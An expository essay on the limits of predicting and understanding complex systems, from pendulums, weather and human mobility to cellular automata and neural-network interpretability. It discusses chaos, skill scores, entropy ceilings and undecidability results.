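# How far complex systems, including neural networks, can be predicted and understood outside tractable regimes

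## What is meant by a complex system, a tractable regime and understanding

A complex system is usually loosely defined as one with many interacting parts whose joint behaviour is not a simple sum of the parts' behaviour. Standard examples are the atmosphere, ecosystems, economies and brains, and some researchers add artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's AI. People can solve or forecast many of these systems well under special conditions, but much less well outside them. How general this pattern is, and what it implies for neural networks, depends on how one defines "complex", "predict" and "understand", none of which has a fixed meaning.

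There is no generally agreed definition of a complex system. The physicist Mark Newman, quoted in *A Review & Framework for Modeling Complex Engineered System Development Processes* (2021), saw "no precise technical definition" but thought most researchers would accept something like the loose one above. *What is a complex system* (Ladyman, Lambert and Wiesner, 2013) reviews the features that the literature attaches to the term and concludes that some are neither necessary nor sufficient for complexity, and that some are too vague or confused to be useful for analysis. The review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) places complex systems between a mechanical clock, whose parts interact simply enough for accurate prediction, and a rolling die.

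Some definitions of a complex system settle in advance whether such systems can be predicted. Xu and colleagues write that complex systems are inherently unpredictable, since otherwise nobody would call them complex. This makes "complex systems are hard to predict" true by definition, so no forecasting record could count against it. The statistician Cosma Shalizi's working definition, given in an online notebook, *Complexity (and/or "Complex Systems")*, comes close to the same problem. It covers nonlinear processes with many strongly interacting components but excludes those that a few variables describe well, so a system stops counting as complex if someone later finds such a description. The loose definition avoids this problem because it does not mention predictability, but it includes a great many systems with little else in common.

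### Pendulums and tractable regimes

A tractable regime is a range of conditions (scale, time span, parameter values, type of input) in which someone can solve or predict a system with feasible effort. A simple pendulum, a weight on a light rod, is enough to show one. The force that pulls the weight back is proportional to the sine of the swing angle, and for small angles the sine is almost equal to the angle itself. Swapping one for the other makes the equation of motion linear, meaning that effects are proportional to causes, and gives the textbook formula for the time of one full swing:

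T₀ = 2π√(L/g)

Here L is the length of the rod and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The formula doesn't include the width of the swing, so it gives the same period for wide and narrow swings. That is nearly right at 10 degrees, where the true period is about 0.2% longer than T₀, but at 90 degrees the true period is 18% longer. Lima and Arun, in *An accurate formula for the period of a simple pendulum*, give the 90-degree error as 15.3% because they divide the difference by the true period rather than by T₀. They also note that at 7 degrees the error passes 0.1%, roughly the smallest error a student with a stopwatch can detect.

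A pendulum is still predictable at 90 degrees, since a computer can solve the full equation to any desired accuracy. Bernoulli's correction of 1749, which multiplies T₀ by 1 + θ²/16 (where θ is the starting angle in radians), keeps the error under 0.1% up to 41 degrees, and the formula that Lima and Arun propose does so up to 74 degrees. The limit of a tractable regime therefore depends on both the system and the method, and a better method can move it.

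When a second pendulum hangs from the first, the motion is chaotic for many starting positions, so two nearly identical starts soon lead to quite different swings. Cabrera, Leonel and Marti (2023), in *Regular and chaotic phase space fraction in the double pendulum*, measured how common this is. They simulated two one-kilogram weights on one-metre strings at energies from 1 to 2,000 joules, using a 100 by 100 grid of starting conditions at each energy. Almost none of the starts were chaotic at the lowest energies. As the energy increased, the chaotic share grew exponentially until it included nearly every start above about 25 joules, then fell steadily from about 100 joules.

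A double pendulum moves regularly at low energy because small swings obey nearly linear equations, as in the single pendulum. At very high energy, gravity has little effect on the fast-moving weights, so the angular momentum stays almost constant and keeps the motion regular. At energies in between, whether the motion is regular or chaotic can depend on the starting point. Cabrera and colleagues found both kinds of motion at 15 joules. *Dynamics and non-integrability of the variable-length double pendulum* (2026) maps a similar mix of regular and chaotic zones, which shifts as the ratio of the masses changes.

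A double pendulum is chaotic, but it has only two moving parts, and hardly anyone would call it a complex system. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) points out that chaos and complexity are separate properties, although many complex systems are also chaotic.

### Chaos and the prediction horizon

Chaos, stated generally, is the growth of small differences in the starting state until two nearly identical systems behave differently. It requires no randomness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes chaotic systems as deterministic and nonlinear, with behaviour that is aperiodic (it never settles into a repeating cycle). A one-line rule from population biology, the logistic map, is already enough:

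next x = 4x(1 − x)

Here x is the size of a population, on a scale from 0 to 1. Stein and Raidl start x at 0.51 in one run and at 0.52 in another. After ten steps, x is about 0.53 in the first run and about 0.996 in the second.

The speed of this divergence sets a prediction horizon, which is how far ahead a forecast stays within a stated error. Suppose the initial measurement is off by a small amount δ, and errors grow exponentially at a rate λ, which mathematicians call the Lyapunov exponent. After a time t the error is about δ·e^(λt). Setting this equal to the largest error one can tolerate, Δ, and solving for the time gives the horizon, which Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, in *Predictability*, state as:

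T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

If a system's errors double every two days, λ is ln 2 divided by 2, or about 0.35 per day. If a hundredfold growth in the error is tolerable, the logarithm is ln 100, about 4.6, and the horizon is about 13 days. Making the initial measurement ten times better raises the logarithm to ln 1,000, about 6.9, and the horizon to about 20 days. This adds less than 7 days, and the next tenfold improvement will add the same again. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, describe this as logarithmic returns on better measurement.

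A doubling time of two days is realistic for weather. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) estimates 1.5 to 2.3 days for current AI weather models, in line with classical estimates. The formula is a simplification because it assumes that errors stay very small and uses a growth rate averaged over a very long time, and a real forecast meets neither condition exactly. It may also overstate how much better measurement extends the forecast horizon. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that in some flows with motion on many scales, the horizon is finite however small the initial error. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, in Physics Today, explains that this limit is much stricter than the one in Lorenz's better-known 1963 model.

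We also can't tell how close today's forecasts come to the horizon just from knowing that it is finite. *Large-scale statistical forecasting models reassess the unpredictability of chaotic systems* (Gilpin, 2023) compared 24 forecasting methods on 135 chaotic systems and reported that large machine-learning models learn unexpectedly much from long observation. On this evidence, "chaotic" shouldn't be treated as a synonym for "unpredictable", though it often is.

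### Coarse-graining

A system with a great many parts is hard to predict in detail, even without chaos. A litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules, and nobody could write down all their positions and speeds, let alone compute where each will go. Yet the air's pressure is easy to predict, because a short equation relates it to volume, temperature and the amount of gas. Pressure is the force of the molecules on each unit area of wall, averaged over an enormous number of collisions, so the path of any one molecule barely affects it.

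Coarse-graining means describing a system by fewer, larger-scale variables and discarding the fine detail. Statistical mechanics, a branch of physics, derives quantities such as pressure from the motion of molecules, and Boffetta and colleagues attribute its rise to the impossibility of handling the full data. Coarse-graining also works in ecology, where Stein and Raidl observe that the sizes of a predator and a prey population can have a workable mathematical description even when the individual hunts do not.

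Coarse-graining can also extend how far ahead a forecast has skill. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) reports that when the time step of Pangu-Weather, an AI weather model, is shortened to one hour, the lead time over which its forecasts have skill drops from 9.3 days to 2.0. The paper attributes the loss to the reduced coarse-graining. Some of it may instead come from accumulated model error, because a model with one-hour steps must run on its own output many more times to cover the same week. The paper also does not equate the fast error growth with that of the real atmosphere.

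Leaving out detail fails when that detail becomes important. Heninger and Johnson give the example of modelling a brain with a few variables per neuron. If a single neuron behaves chaotically, and the character of that chaos also changes unpredictably, no such summary will be good enough, and the modeller will have to include proteins or even finer detail.

### Neural networks and their training

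An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many small units, called neurons by analogy with the brain. Each neuron takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The neurons usually sit in layers, and the output of one layer is the input of the next. Each connection has one weight, and a large model has billions of weights. Once a designer has fixed the layout, the weights (with a few added constants) determine what the network computes.

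Nobody chooses the weights by hand. Training begins with random values. A computer runs the network on an example, say a photograph with the label "cat", and a formula called the loss measures how far the output is from the right answer. Calculus then gives the gradient, which shows for every weight how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

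new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

In one training step, a weight of 0.80 with a gradient of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1 becomes 0.75. The computer repeats this for all the weights over very many examples. The gradient for one weight depends on the current values of the others, so the parts of a network interact throughout training, and the network fits the loose definition of a complex system.

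*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) stresses that nothing about neural network training is hidden, and sees complexity as the obstacle to a theory. Researchers have the exact update rule and can record every weight at every step. This is an important difference from the atmosphere, whose state meteorologists must infer from scattered instruments.

Stein and Raidl agree about the access but deny that it amounts to understanding. One standard they use is pragmatic understanding, which scientists have if they can anticipate the characteristic consequences of a system's rules without doing the exact calculation, and can intervene successfully. By that standard, someone may have a complete description of a training run and still not understand it. Other people use "understanding" to mean knowledge of the mechanism, the parts and steps that produce a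 given behaviour. An engineer might have either kind of understanding without the other.

Prediction is also distinct from explanation. Xu and colleagues repeat a saying from economics that no theory can predict a crisis but many can explain one. They conclude that a correct prediction supports a theory better than an explanation after the event. That seems right, but a correct prediction need not come with an explanation.

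### Three readings of one claim

"Complex systems are predictable only in narrow regimes" can therefore mean at least three things.

It may mean that nobody can compute a system's exact state far in the future. Chaos is one reason to believe this. Another is computational irreducibility, which means that no method finds a system's later state faster than running it step by step.

A stronger reading is that even statistics such as averages, frequencies and the range of likely outcomes are unreliable. This does not follow from being unable to predict exact trajectories. Air pressure is predictable even though nobody can follow a single molecule for long. Heninger and Johnson note that for relatively simple chaotic systems, the statistics of the motion remain predictable when the particular motion is not. They add that the statistics can also be unreliable if the distribution of outcomes drifts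 unpredictably, or if the system has several long-run patterns of behaviour and falls into one depending on how it started. Much disagreement comes from mixing up the two readings. In a forum exchange, *How should we model complex systems*, one participant doubts that anyone can precisely predict the detailed state of an entire complex system. The other concedes that this may be so, but makes the compatible claim that people still predict particular variables with substantial skill.

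The claim may also be about mechanism, that outside a narrow regime nobody can find out how the system produces its behaviour. Failed forecasts do not establish this. The double pendulum has simple equations, and physicists know why it swings as it does, but they cannot predict where it will be after a long chaotic run. Successful forecasts do not refute the claim either, because a statistical model may extrapolate a series accurately while its users know nothing about what generates the series.

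"Narrow" needs the same care, since a regime can be narrow in several respects:

- Time span. Weather forecasts hold for days. Calculations of the planets' orbits hold for tens of millions of years and then fail for the same reason, chaos.
- Resolution, as with a gas, where the pressure is predictable and the path of one molecule is not.
- Parameter range. The textbook pendulum formula needs a small swing, and the double pendulum is orderly at low and at very high energy.
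- Kind of instance. A method for drawing up timetables may be hopeless on the hardest timetable anyone could devise (the worst case) and quick on those that schools actually need (the typical case).
- Kind of input. An account of how a network sorts daylight photographs may not hold for pictures taken at night, even though no weight has changed.

The resolution and time span of a tractable regime can vary independently. Gas pressure is predictable only at a coarse resolution, which excludes nearly everything one could ask about the individual molecules, but it is predictable far ahead, since the pressure in a sealed tank at a steady temperature will be much the same next year.

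## How prediction and understanding are measured in different fields

A forecast can be right nearly all the time and still be worth little. Someone who says every morning that it will not rain in Cairo will seldom be wrong, and needs to know nothing about weather to do it. Forecasters therefore compare their errors with those of a simple baseline, and call the improvement skill:

skill = 1 − (forecast error / baseline error)

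A forecast's skill is 1 if it is perfect, 0 if it only matches the baseline, and negative if it is worse than the baseline.

### Skill and baselines

The Brier score is a common measure of error for forecasts stated as probabilities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not). Suppose it rains on 30% of days. A baseline that gives a 30% chance of rain every day has an error of 0.49 on each wet day and 0.09 on each dry day, for an average of 0.21. If a weather service scores 0.14 over the same days, its skill, the fraction of the baseline's error it removes, is 1 − 0.14/0.21, or about 0.33.

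A forecast's skill score depends heavily on the choice of baseline. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, an online guide for meteorologists, lists three usual baselines: random chance, the long-run average (climatology), and persistence, which means forecasting no change. Suppose the town's weather switches between wet and dry on 16% of days. Forecasting with full confidence that tomorrow will be like today then gives a Brier score of 0.16, and the same service has a skill of only 0.125 against that baseline. An older copy of the guide, kept by the Australian research body CAWCR, notes that forecasts may become more accurate simply because the weather has become easier to forecast, which is a reason to use a baseline.

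Weather centres also score whole maps. They subtract the climate average from both the forecast and the observations, so that the score does not reward predicting normal seasonal differences, and then correlate what remains. The resulting anomaly correlation runs from −1 to +1. According to the current guide from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), the forecast positions of large weather systems are no longer useful when the value is below 0.6. An earlier guide, ECMWF (2015), describes 0.6 as an empirical finding and adds that at 0.5 a forecast has the same error as one based on the climate average.

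If the forecast and observed anomalies have the same variance σ² and there is no overall bias, the forecast's mean squared error is 2σ²(1 − r), where r is the correlation between them. Always forecasting the climate average gives an error of σ², so the two errors are equal when r is 0.5. At the 0.6 threshold, the forecast's error is 0.8σ², so its skill relative to the climate average is 0.2.

Other fields have their own scores, and not all of them have an agreed baseline.

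| Field | What researchers score | Usual baseline | Reading the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Anomaly correlation | Climate average for the time of year | 1 is perfect; 0.6 is the usual threshold of usefulness |
| Earthquakes | Information gain per earthquake | A reference model, often with a constant rate at each place | 0 is no better than the reference; higher is better |
| Epidemics | Interval score | The latest count carried forward, with a margin based on past changes | Lower is better |
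| Social science | R² on held-out people | The average outcome, predicted for everyone | 1 is perfect; 0 is no better than the average |
| Scaling laws | Error in extrapolating from small models to a larger one | No standard one | Lower is better |
| Explanations of neural networks | Faithfulness to the network's outputs or internal steps | No standard one; sometimes parts chosen at random | Depends on what has to match |

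Information gain is roughly the average logarithm of the ratio between the probability a model gave to the earthquakes that occurred and the probability the reference model gave them. With base-2 logarithms, a gain of 3 bits means the model typically gave those earthquakes eight times as much probability as the reference model did.

An interval score adds the width of a forecast range to a penalty for missing the outcome, so lower scores are better. For a range meant to contain the outcome 90% of the time, the penalty is 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside. A forecast of 100 to 200 hospital admissions scores 100 if the true number is 180, and 300 if it is 210. Narrowing the range to 170 to 190 lowers the score to 20 if the true number is 180, but raises it to 420 if it is 210.

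R² is the skill formula with squared errors and the average as the baseline. "Held-out" people are those whose data the researchers did not use to fit the model. Holding people out matters because a flexible model can memorise the data it was fitted to.

A scaling law is a fitted formula relating an AI model's performance to its size, its training data or the computing power used. Researchers fit the formula to small models and check it on a larger one. Because these checks have no standard baseline, their results can look better than they are. Suppose the best small model has a loss of 2.10, the formula predicts 2.02 for a large model, and the true value is 2.00. Assuming no improvement would give a prediction of 2.10, which is only 5% off but has no skill. The formula's error is 1%, a fifth of that, so its skill is 0.8.

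*Forecast verification using information and noise*, an ECMWF memorandum, argues that the usual weather scores mix bias with uncertainty. A model that is always two degrees too warm can have the same mean squared error as one that is two degrees out in an unpredictable direction, but only the first is easy to correct.

### Upper bounds from entropy

While a skill score rates a particular forecast, some researchers estimate the best accuracy any method could reach. Song et al. (2010) did this for people's movements, using three months of billing records from 50,000 mobile phone users. The records showed the nearest phone tower each time someone used their phone, and each tower covered about three square kilometres. After dropping the 5,000 users with the most gaps in their records, Song et al. estimated the entropy of each remaining user's hourly sequence of towers.

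Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain the next item in a sequence is to someone who knows the earlier ones. An entropy of S bits is equivalent to a choice among 2^S equally likely items. If a typical user had moved at random among the places they visited, the entropy of their movements would have been about 6 bits, equivalent to 64 places. The actual entropy was about 0.8 bits, equivalent to 1.74 places.

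A result called Fano's inequality turns entropy into a ceiling on accuracy. The ceiling is the value of p that solves:

S = H(p) + (1 − p) log₂(N − 1)

Here N is the number of places and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). Suppose the most likely next place has probability p. The entropy is greatest when the other N − 1 places share the remaining probability equally. The right-hand side is the entropy in that case, so the true entropy cannot be higher. Since the right-hand side falls as p rises, for any given S, p cannot exceed the solution. Xu and colleagues show that the argument still holds after averaging over all possible histories.

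For S = 0.8 bits and N = 45, the ceiling is about 0.92. At p = 0.92, H(p) is 0.40 and the second term is 0.08 × 5.46, or 0.44, so the sum is 0.84, slightly too high. At p = 0.925 the sum is 0.79, slightly too low. With 64 places the ceiling would be 0.93, and the ceilings of Song et al.'s users clustered around the same value. Naming the place a user visited most often at that hour of the week was right about 70% of the time.

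The ceiling applies only to forecasts made from the information used to calculate it. Xu and colleagues describe a study by Bagrow and colleagues of 927 Twitter users, in which a user's own past posts allowed at most 53.8% accuracy in predicting the next word. Adding posts by the people they interacted with raised the estimated ceiling to 64%. The limit Song et al. calculated for phone customers would likewise be different if the forecaster could also read their diaries.

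The measured upper limit on predictability also depends on how the researcher divides space and time. Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2016), in *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility*, repeated the calculation with location data from 604 people in Copenhagen. At a scale close to Song et al.'s, the limit was 95.5%, but most of this apparent predictability came from people not moving, since always guessing that a person would stay put was right 88.3% of the time. When they left out the time spent in one place and considered only where a person would go next, the limit fell to 71.1%.

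Entropy also has to be estimated from a finite record. Song et al. used a method based on data compression, in which longer repeats of earlier stretches of a sequence give a lower entropy estimate. *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility* (2018) argues that a compressed record can't be shorter on average than the entropy allows but may well be longer, in which case the method would overstate the uncertainty and put the ceiling on predictability too low. Xu and colleagues note that the estimate converges on the true value as the record grows, but a few months of someone's movements may not be long enough.

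*On the Inability of Markov Models to Capture Criticality in Human Mobility* (2018) objects more broadly that Fano's inequality assumes a known probability distribution and a Markov process, in which the next state depends only on the current one, whereas human movement has an unknown distribution and long-range correlations. The objection about Markov processes seems too strong, since Xu and colleagues' derivation conditions on the whole history. The objection about the unknown distribution is harder to dismiss, because the inequality is a theorem about true probabilities and researchers have only estimates of them. If people's habits change, there may be no fixed distribution to estimate.

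The estimated ceiling on predictability can also be too high. Song et al. set N, the number of possible next locations, to the number of places a user had ever visited, including those too far away to reach within an hour. Xu and colleagues report that Smith and colleagues counted only places reachable in one step, which lowered the ceiling by more than 30% at some resolutions.

In *Approaching the limit of predictability in human mobility*, Lu, Wetter and colleagues estimated an average ceiling of 88% on how accurately the locations of 500,000 phone users in Côte d'Ivoire could be predicted. Markov models reached 87% accuracy on trajectories the paper classes as stationary and 95% on those it classes as non-stationary. The 95% does not strictly break the ceiling, because it covers only part of the population and the 88% is an average over all of it, not a limit on every case.

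It therefore helps to separate intrinsic limits, which no forecaster could pass with the given information, from practical limits, which come from today's instruments, methods or computing power. Xu and colleagues recommend comparing the two before investing in better algorithms, because a small gap leaves little to gain. That is sensible if the intrinsic limit is estimated correctly, but the mobility studies show that a supposedly intrinsic limit can move by twenty points or more when the question changes. The prediction horizon of a simple chaotic system is partly practical, since better measurements lengthen it a little. The finite horizon that Lorenz proposed for flows with motion on many scales would be intrinsic.

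### Philosophical accounts of understanding

Understanding has no equivalent of the skill score. The philosopher Carl Hempel thought it was not a proper subject for the philosophy of science and, according to *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022), regarded it as a subjective by-product of scientific work. The feeling of understanding is unreliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by the psychologist Frank Keil on people who think they know how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, but are badly mistaken. Later philosophers have looked instead at what people can do when they understand something.

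James Woodward holds that an explanation must answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* illustrates this with the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire. Coulomb's law explains the field and also gives the field that would result if someone bent the wire into a loop. The wire's colour does not help explain the field, because changing the colour would not change the field. Hitchcock and Woodward add that the imagined change must be an intervention, which affects the outcome only through the supposed cause. For example, a falling barometer precedes a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not cause one.

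Woodward's account also allows explanations to have a limited range. Under Hooke's law, a spring pulls back in proportion to how far it is stretched. The law holds for moderate stretches and fails when the spring breaks, but it still explains the spring's behavior within that range. A deeper explanation covers more changes. Galileo's law gives a falling body's speed after a certain time near the Earth's surface, while Newton's law of gravitation also gives its speed on a heavier planet.

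The most detailed explanation always seems best, because it can answer the most questions, a difficulty the encyclopedia attributes to Franklin-Hall and Weslake. This is a serious problem for neural networks, because anyone who has all the weights can answer any question of the form "what if this input or weight were different?" by making the change and running the network. If that were enough for understanding, every engineer with a copy of a model would already understand it. One possible reply is that coarse variables sometimes make finer ones nearly irrelevant, as pressure and temperature do for the individual molecules of a gas, so an explanation loses little by leaving out the detail.

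Henk de Regt's test, the source of Stein and Raidl's pragmatic standard, is whether scientists can see roughly what follows from a theory without brute calculation. He calls a theory that passes "intelligible", according to a review of his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. For example, someone who pictures a gas as molecules striking the walls of a container can see at once that squeezing the gas into half the space will raise the pressure. De Regt counts a phenomenon as understood if it has an explanation that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and does not contradict itself.

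By this test, whether something is understood depends partly on who is trying to understand it. De Regt and Dieks (2003), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, accept this and argue that which theories are intelligible can change over time. The reviewer worries, among other things, that the conditions are too easy to meet. An invented story that fits the known facts might meet them, and it's hard to see why that should count as understanding. De Regt, in *Scientific understanding*, is also willing to relax the requirement that understanding be based on truth, pointing out that scientists often gain understanding from highly unrealistic or even fictional models. This is a reasonable description of physics, but it allows for an account of a neural network that is easy to reason with and wrong about what the network does.

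### Practical tests

Researchers can test a claim to understanding in several ways. *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025) proposes one, an exam-like set of what-if questions that vary with the type of understanding being tested. For example, a driver and an engine designer would need different questions.

Researchers can test counterfactuals in a neural network by changing its internal activity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adapt three conditions for saying that a pattern of activity inside a network represents some property of the input. For example, to represent the language of a text, a pattern must first carry information about the language, which is the only condition that a correlation alone would meet. Second, removing that information must make the network worse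 at its task. Third, copying the pattern from a French text into a run on an English one must make the network more likely to treat the English text as French.

Another kind of test is whether knowledge transfers to new conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of car mechanics who can make sense of engines they have never seen. Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that deep learning does poorly on this test because its known regularities, such as improvement with more computing power, mostly hold in closely related settings. Nguyen contrasts them with gravity, which acts on the Earth's surface and also keeps the Moon in orbit.

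Repair is perhaps the most practical test of understanding, although people can also repair things by trial and error. For example, adding a road can slow traffic across a whole network, an effect called Braess's paradox. Xu and colleagues explain that planners who understand the mechanism can identify the roads that cause the slowdown and close them under the right conditions.

Understanding may also take the form of compression. A long record of an ideal pendulum's positions can be reduced to an equation and a starting state, which are enough to regenerate the record. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that understanding and compression are closely related, but point out that a zip file is also compressed and is no easier to understand than the original. The short description must also be one that people can use.

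An explanation of a network can match its outputs without matching its steps. For example, a person can add the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, or multiply 100 by 101 and halve the result. Both methods give 5,050, so an explanation that described one would correctly predict the other's output but be wrong about its steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate results match the network's at each layer, for a stated range of inputs. How close the match must be depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can accept a less accurate explanation than someone who has to guarantee its safety.

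### Prediction without understanding, and the reverse

A forecaster can predict accurately and still fail all of these tests. In Copenhagen, guessing that people would stay where they were was right 88.3% of the time, and making that guess requires no idea of why anyone stays or leaves. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* argues that scientists would not be satisfied with a hypothetical system that gave them no understanding, even if its scientific impact were very large.

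People can also understand a phenomenon without being able to predict when it will occur. Xu and colleagues count "phantom" traffic jams, which come and go without an accident or roadworks, among the puzzles that research on complex systems has solved. These jams are stop-and-go waves, which form when one driver's braking passes back through dense traffic and grows. Knowing this doesn't let us predict which driver will set off the next one. In *Towards Ideal Understanding*, Hubert and Malfatti (2023) go further and argue that it is unreasonable to require novel predictions even for ideal understanding. This need not conflict with Xu and colleagues' preference for prediction as evidence, since a successful prediction can support an explanation without being part of understanding itself.

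Knowing the mechanism can improve prediction, especially for inputs that nobody has tested. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook discuss CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. CLIP would classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. They write that researchers could not have foreseen this through ordinary reliability testing. Researchers who examined the inside of the model found neurons that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and similar ones easy to predict. This is a single, favourable case, but it shows why a good test score on familiar inputs is not enough to predict behaviour on strange ones.

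### Comparing fields

Some comparisons between fields still make sense. Researchers can compare whether forecasts beat a reasonable baseline, and how quickly their skill declines as they extend further into the future or further from the conditions in which they were fitted. They can also roughly compare the gap between achieved accuracy and the estimated maximum, if the accuracy and the maximum are based on the same information and resolution.

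Comparing the scores themselves is riskier, even when the formulas agree, because the baselines can differ. On the assumptions above, a weather forecast with an anomaly correlation of 0.6 has a skill of 0.2, and by the same formula so does a social scientist's model with an R² of 0.2. But the forecast's baseline already accounts for the place and the time of year, while the social scientist's is one average for everybody. Measured against a single yearly average, the same forecast would usually score much higher, because predicting the seasons would then count towards its skill.

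Other comparisons have no clear meaning. The 93% in Song et al. is an upper limit on the share of correct guesses among a few dozen places, so it does not show that people's movements are more predictable than their incomes, where prediction might be measured by R². Faithfulness scores are even less comparable, because they measure how well an explanation matches a network whose outputs anyone can get by running it. A high score is not evidence that the network's behaviour on new kinds of input is easier to forecast than the weather.

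## What proofs about computation rule out, and what they leave predictable

Perfect measurements would remove the limits that chaos sets on forecasting, but some questions about the long-run future would still be impossible to answer in general, because some physical systems can act as computers.

### The halting problem

In 1936 Alan Turing described an idealised computer, now called a Turing machine. It has an endless tape of symbols and a head that reads one symbol at a time. A fixed table lists, for each combination of symbol and internal state, what the head writes, which state comes next, and whether the head moves left or right. With enough time, such a machine can run any program an ordinary computer can.

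Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. If there were such a procedure, someone could write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses the procedure to find out whether that program stops when given its own text, and then does the opposite. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it ran forever. This is a contradiction, so the procedure cannot exist. Mathematicians call a question undecidable if no procedure answers it correctly in every case.

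Rice's theorem extends this to nearly any question about what programs do, rather than how they are written. For example, no procedure can tell for every program whether it stops on at least one input, or on infinitely many. The only exceptions are questions with the same answer for all programs.

### A computer with one moving part

Moore (1990), in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, showed that a single particle bouncing between a finite number of mirrors can simulate a Turing machine. The binary digits of the particle's position store the tape. Doubling a binary number shifts its digits one place to the left, and halving it shifts them to the right, so mirrors that spread or squeeze the possible paths by a factor of two shift the tape. The leading digits, which hold the current symbol and the machine's internal state, determine which region the particle is in.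 Each region has its own mirrors, which change those digits according to the machine's rules.

Halting corresponds to the particle entering a certain region, so no general method can tell whether the particle will ever get there, even from an exactly known start. Moore used Rice's theorem to extend the result to other questions, such as whether the path ever repeats. Even long-run averages such as the Lyapunov exponent are uncomputable, whereas in ordinary chaos they are often predictable. This kind of unpredictability doesn't require chaos. In the example Moore simulated, nearby paths separated more slowly than exponentially.

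Physicists have since found undecidable questions in more realistic settings. Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) describes Cubitt, Pérez-García and Wolf's theoretical quantum material, for which no general method can tell whether lifting it out of its lowest energy state requires some minimum amount of energy. Miranda and colleagues constructed a fluid flow in which it is undecidable whether a floating object will ever reach a given region.

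All these constructions need something infinite, such as a grid of infinitely many atoms or a position with infinitely many digits. According to *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018), storing a tape of n cells in a position takes a precision of roughly 2⁻ⁿ. A position on a one-metre line, specified to within the width of an atom, has only about 33 binary digits. A machine with a tape that short has finitely many configurations, so it must either stop or return to an earlier one, and running it for long enough will show which.

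Noise also weakens these results. Braverman, Grigo and Rojas proved in *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics* (2012) that adding a small random jolt to each step of a system with finitely many variables, confined to a bounded region, makes its long-run statistics computable for almost every size of jolt. Noise makes the next few steps harder to predict, but it also erases the least significant digits, which served as memory. *Tight space-noise tradeoffs in computing the ergodic measure* (2015) puts the memory of such a system at roughly the logarithm of 1 over the noise level, so making the noise ten times smaller adds only a few binary digits of memory.

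Something computable can still take far too long to compute in practice, and the theorem does not cover systems that can grow without limit. A computer that can keep adding storage can run any program despite noise. Braverman and colleagues conjecture that no system with finitely many variables can do this.

### Computational irreducibility

An astronomer can work out where a planet will be in a thousand years without calculating its position on every day in between. *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (Wolfram, 1985) treats physical processes as computations, which we can always reproduce by simulating each step. It calls a process computationally irreducible if no method finds the outcome substantially faster than this simulation.

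Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of black and white cells that all change colour together in steps. A cell's next colour depends on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight colour patterns, and a rule sets the next colour for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 of these "elementary" rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255. Some soon settle down or repeat, while others produce patterns that look random or contain moving structures that interact in complicated ways. Wolfram conjectured from numerical experiments that most of the rules with complicated behaviour are irreducible, and that irreducibility in nature explains why complex systems are so hard to model.

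Rule 110 can carry out any computation, so questions about its endless future are undecidable, but this does not by itself show that finding the millionth row takes about as much work as running a million steps. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld call the definition of irreducibility somewhat loose and, for lack of a better choice, treat irreducibility as equivalent to undecidability. They call rule 110 the only elementary rule proved irreducible, but only in that sense. They also found a modest shortcut. Many patterns can't appear in rule 110 after the first few steps, and leaving them out shrinks the lookup table for blocks of 21 cells to about 3% of its full size.

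Rule 30 shows how hard such proofs are. When it starts from one black cell, its centre column of colours looks random. Wolfram reported in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* that the column had not begun to repeat in its first billion steps, but he had no proof that it never would. The third prize question, listed in Silicon UK's *Stephen Wolfram Announces $30,000 in Prizes in Rule 30 Contest*, was whether computing the nth cell of the column takes at least on the order of n operations. Direct simulation takes about n² cell updates, so even a proof that the answer is yes would not rule out a much faster method.

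Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science*, credits Erica Jen with a partial result from 1986, a proof that no pair of columns in rule 30 can ever repeat. *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30* (2023) gives another. It proves that the runs of black cells along one edge of the pattern have lengths 1, 3, 1, 4, 1, 3, 1, 6 and so on, a regular nested sequence that never becomes periodic. So part of a pattern that looks random can have a simple description.

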